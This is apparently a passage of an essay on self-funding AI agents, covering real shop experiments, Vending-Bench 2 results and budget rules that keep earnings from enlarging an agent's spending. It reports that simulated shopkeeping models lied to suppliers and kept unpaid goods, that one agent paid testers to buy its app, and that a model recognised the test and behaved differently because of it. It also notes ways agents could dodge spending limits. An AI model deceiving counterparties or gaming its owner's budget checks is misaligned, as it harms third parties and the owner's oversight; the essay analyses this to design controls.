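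Automaton, an AI agent that Sigil Wen announced in February 2026, needs money to keep running. According to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, it starts with a cryptocurrency wallet, pays for its own servers and processing, and stops when the wallet is empty. It can build products and sell services, and if it is profitable, it can pay for a copy of itself that has its own wallet. Pplware doesn't report how much Automaton has earned. The developer Can Koylan, who built a similar agent, reports in *Building a Self-Sustaining AI* that it had earned $0.00 after 182 cycles. By then it had submitted more than 30 pieces of code to other people's projects and had three accepted.

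Bottleneck Labs gave an agent named Saul, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing iPhone app and 24 hours to grow the business. Saul had $250 in a bank account, $100 on a virtual card and unlimited tokens. It finished with $250.50 of that $350 and no new revenue, and the app went from 61 users to 66. The $99.50 drop is exactly the price of a 50-person testing campaign Saul had set up. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports a $447 loss in its headline, so the other $347.50 must be a cost outside those accounts. It may be the bill for the 320.7 million prompt tokens, at about $1.08 per million, but the balances aren't enough to confirm that.

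Saul's own accounts recorded less than a quarter of the headline loss, for whatever reason. Saul also didn't need to economise on tokens, since it didn't pay for them. It didn't detect when a web browser used up all the computer's memory, and it lost three hours to the resulting crash.

Saul also configured the testing campaign to encourage testers to pay for the app, in effect paying customers to buy the product. Such a campaign can raise revenue while losing money, which matters if an owner uses revenue to decide how much an agent may spend.

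In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a Claude agent in charge of a small office shop. The agent lost money at first and let staff talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Results later improved, but IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that the second phase introduced a newer model, new instructions, extra tools and new roles together, so nobody can tell which helped. In a version at the *Wall Street Journal*, the agent started with $1,000 and ruined the business with purchases including a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

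In a larger experiment, Andon Labs then gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and a shop in San Francisco, which the company had leased for three years at $7,500 a month. The rent totals $270,000, and Luna's money would cover about 13 months of it. If the shop fails, Andon Labs, not Luna, will owe the remaining rent. By September 2026 the shop was losing money fast, according to the news site SFGate, which visited it and is cited in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The founders say they opened the shop to learn what agents can't do, not to make a profit.

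In November 2026, a developer who goes by Vechen claimed that a Gemini 4 Neon agent had begun earning money without instructions after he told it that its owner had died. He said the agent opened a cryptocurrency wallet, created about 40 sub-agents and won roughly $5 in online contests in 30 hours, according to OhmyNews. Nobody else has confirmed this, and Vechen had connected the agent to his own software for scheduling its work and modifying its code. Even if the claim is true, the agent earned only about 17 cents an hour, which would have to pay for running it and its sub-agents.

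The wider market is also small. AgentMarketIndex's *Where AI agent services actually make money* tracks services that AI agents can call and pay for automatically. On 2 December 2026 it valued 30 days of calls to 96,056 services at $74,931, or about 78 cents per service, and one service accounted for almost half of the total. These values are the number of calls multiplied by the advertised price, not revenue, and providers may give discounts or never collect the money. Any money they do collect may go to people or companies rather than agents. The agent that reinvests $100 at 20% would run out of customers well before 37 cycles, because by then it would have about $85,000, more than the advertised value of this entire market for a month.

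### Results in a simulated business

Agents do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. It is told that it will be "judged solely" on its final bank balance. It also needs money to keep operating, because the run ends early if it fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

| Model | Model fees for a year's run | Average final balance |
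|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $810 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $104 | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $476 | $9,235 |

These figures come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.7 finished between GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5, with about $11,200 and $10,500. Astra's gain is about $41 a day, and a real machine that earned that much would cover those fees many times over. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times Astra's result, so market size isn't what limits the agents.

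Some models increased their balances by cheating suppliers. Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda, then told a competitor it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. A penalty on spending gives an agent another reason to cheat, because a lie that lowers the price also lowers the penalty.

A more recent result makes the scores harder to interpret. In November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. The model recognised the test, remembered details from the paper about it, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trick. It placed small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. Its caution with money may reflect what it believed about the test, and it might spend more or less freely in a real shop.

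### Limits that earnings can't cancel

An owner who wants to limit the scale of an agent's business has to stop revenue from offsetting spending. The table shows the effect of several rules on the agent that starts with $100 and earns 20% a cycle. The last column gives the combined amount the agent and its owner have after 25 cycles.

| Rule | Gross spending | Total money at the end |
|---|---|---|
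| Net spending of at most $100 | $47,200 | $9,540 |
| Owner takes 10% of any balance above $100 each cycle | $13,320 | $2,760 |
| Gross spending of at most $100 per cycle | $2,500 | $600 |
| Gross spending of at most $100 in total | $100 | $120 |
| All revenue goes to the owner, with no refills | $100 | $120 |

The simplest remedy is to limit gross spending. The main drawback is that a grocer might spend $10,000 to make $500, while a consultant makes $500 by spending $10, so the owner has to set a separate limit for each kind of business. The limit also has to be a cap, because a charge on each dollar spent can either leave the agent expanding as before or stop it from trading at all. For example, if the agent values each dollar at 1 unit and earns a 20% return, trading is still profitable with a charge of 10 cents per gross dollar but loses money with a charge of 25 cents.

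An agent can also do business without spending anything up front. Instead of buying stock for $100 and selling it for $120, it could take a $20 commission and ask the customer to pay the supplier $100 directly. It could also buy on credit. A gross limit should therefore count commitments when the agent makes them. For a lease like Luna's, that means counting $270,000 at signing instead of $7,500 a month.

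#### Moving the earnings away

If revenue goes to an account that the agent can't draw on, the agent's own balance limits its spending. This works well when money is a means, because earning more no longer buys the agent more GPU-hours. It works less well when money is the goal and the objective counts the owner's account, because the agent still has a reason to expand, and therefore to borrow or press the owner for a larger budget.

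Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for agents that can create copies of themselves. Each copy can keep its own wallet, all copies can share a wallet from which the developer can withdraw funds, or each copy can keep its own wallet but pass on a share of any balance above a threshold as a tax. Untaxed separate wallets don't limit spending, and a tax limits it only if the rate is high enough. With a 20% return and a threshold of $100, the agent's balance keeps growing if the tax takes less than a sixth of the surplus each cycle. The agent has about $1,420 after 25 cycles at a 10% tax, while at 50% its balance levels off at $125.

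Keeping the agent's balance low has a serious drawback if the agent stops when it runs out of money, because the survival bandit's interests diverge most from its principal's when it is close to running out. An owner who takes the earnings away should therefore also pay for the agent's computing. The agent is then no longer self-funding, and the owner has to subsidise it through bad months. Taking the earnings away also fails if the agent can direct customers to a different account, for example by opening its own wallet.

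#### Charging in units the agent can't earn

A designer can penalize the use of GPU-hours or tokens without subtracting revenue from the penalty. The agent then can't reduce its penalty by selling stock, but its objective can still let it trade compute for money. If a dollar is worth 1 unit and a GPU-hour incurs a penalty of 1 unit, the agent will use any hour that earns more than a dollar. To limit an agent that values money, the designer needs a fixed allowance of hours that the agent can't increase.

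The allowance has to cover substitutes too. An agent that has used its 50 GPU-hours but has $9,540 in the bank could rent another 3,180 hours at $3 each, pay a different company's model to do the work, or hire people, as Saul hired testers. The more the agent earns, the more of these substitutes it can afford, so an allowance of hours works best alongside a limit on money.

#### Asking before the budget grows

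An owner who doesn't want a fixed limit can let the agent spend up to $100 a cycle and require approval for any increase. If each approval doubles the limit, seven are enough for spending to grow from $100 to the $7,950 of the 25th cycle. That is little work for one agent, but a company with a thousand agents would have to make seven thousand decisions, and its reviewers might soon approve requests without reading them.

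Approval is a useful check only if it is based on the right figures. If the owner raises the budget whenever revenue rises, the agent can pay a customer $10 to buy a $10 product, which adds $10 of revenue but no profit. The reviewer should look at profit after all costs, including tokens that the owner pays for, and at how the agent made that profit. The owner is also tempted to keep raising the limit when results are good, as Turner warned about impact budgets.

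### What a fixed budget gives up

The strict rules in the table are expensive for an owner who wants profit. A limit of $100 per cycle leaves $600 after 25 cycles, compared with $9,540 without the limit, and the business turns away customers. If the limit was meant only to avoid wasting money, it failed, because it blocked spending that paid for itself.

The same argument applies to companies whose staff use AI. When the media company Every adopted GPT-5.6 Sol, its daily use rose from 11,520 credits to 26,685. Every's *Our AI Costs Jumped 230 Percent* explains that the company held off setting token budgets partly because valuable ideas could come from anyone in the company. A cap set in advance might have blocked the most useful work along with the waste. But people made those spending decisions, and a company can question its staff about a bill more easily than it can find out why an agent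 placed an order.

For an owner who cares only about money, a limit on net spending is better than a limit on gross activity, because it caps the loss and lets a profitable business grow. But some harms don't appear in the accounts. Saul sent unwanted emails to the app's testers, and the simulated shopkeepers lied to suppliers. An agent that does a hundred times as much business can harm a hundred times as many people in these ways, and its profit doesn't compensate them. An owner who wants to review an agent's conduct while the damage is still small needs a limit on gross activity, even if every purchase is profitable.

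At present that limit costs most owners little, because the agents running real businesses have mostly lost money. A cap on Luna's spending would probably have saved Andon Labs money. This may change, since the best score on Vending-Bench 2 has been rising by about $820 a month. Once an agent reliably earns 20% on whatever it spends, each dollar the limit stops it from spending costs its owner 20 cents of profit a cycle, and the owner will have a growing reason to remove the limit.
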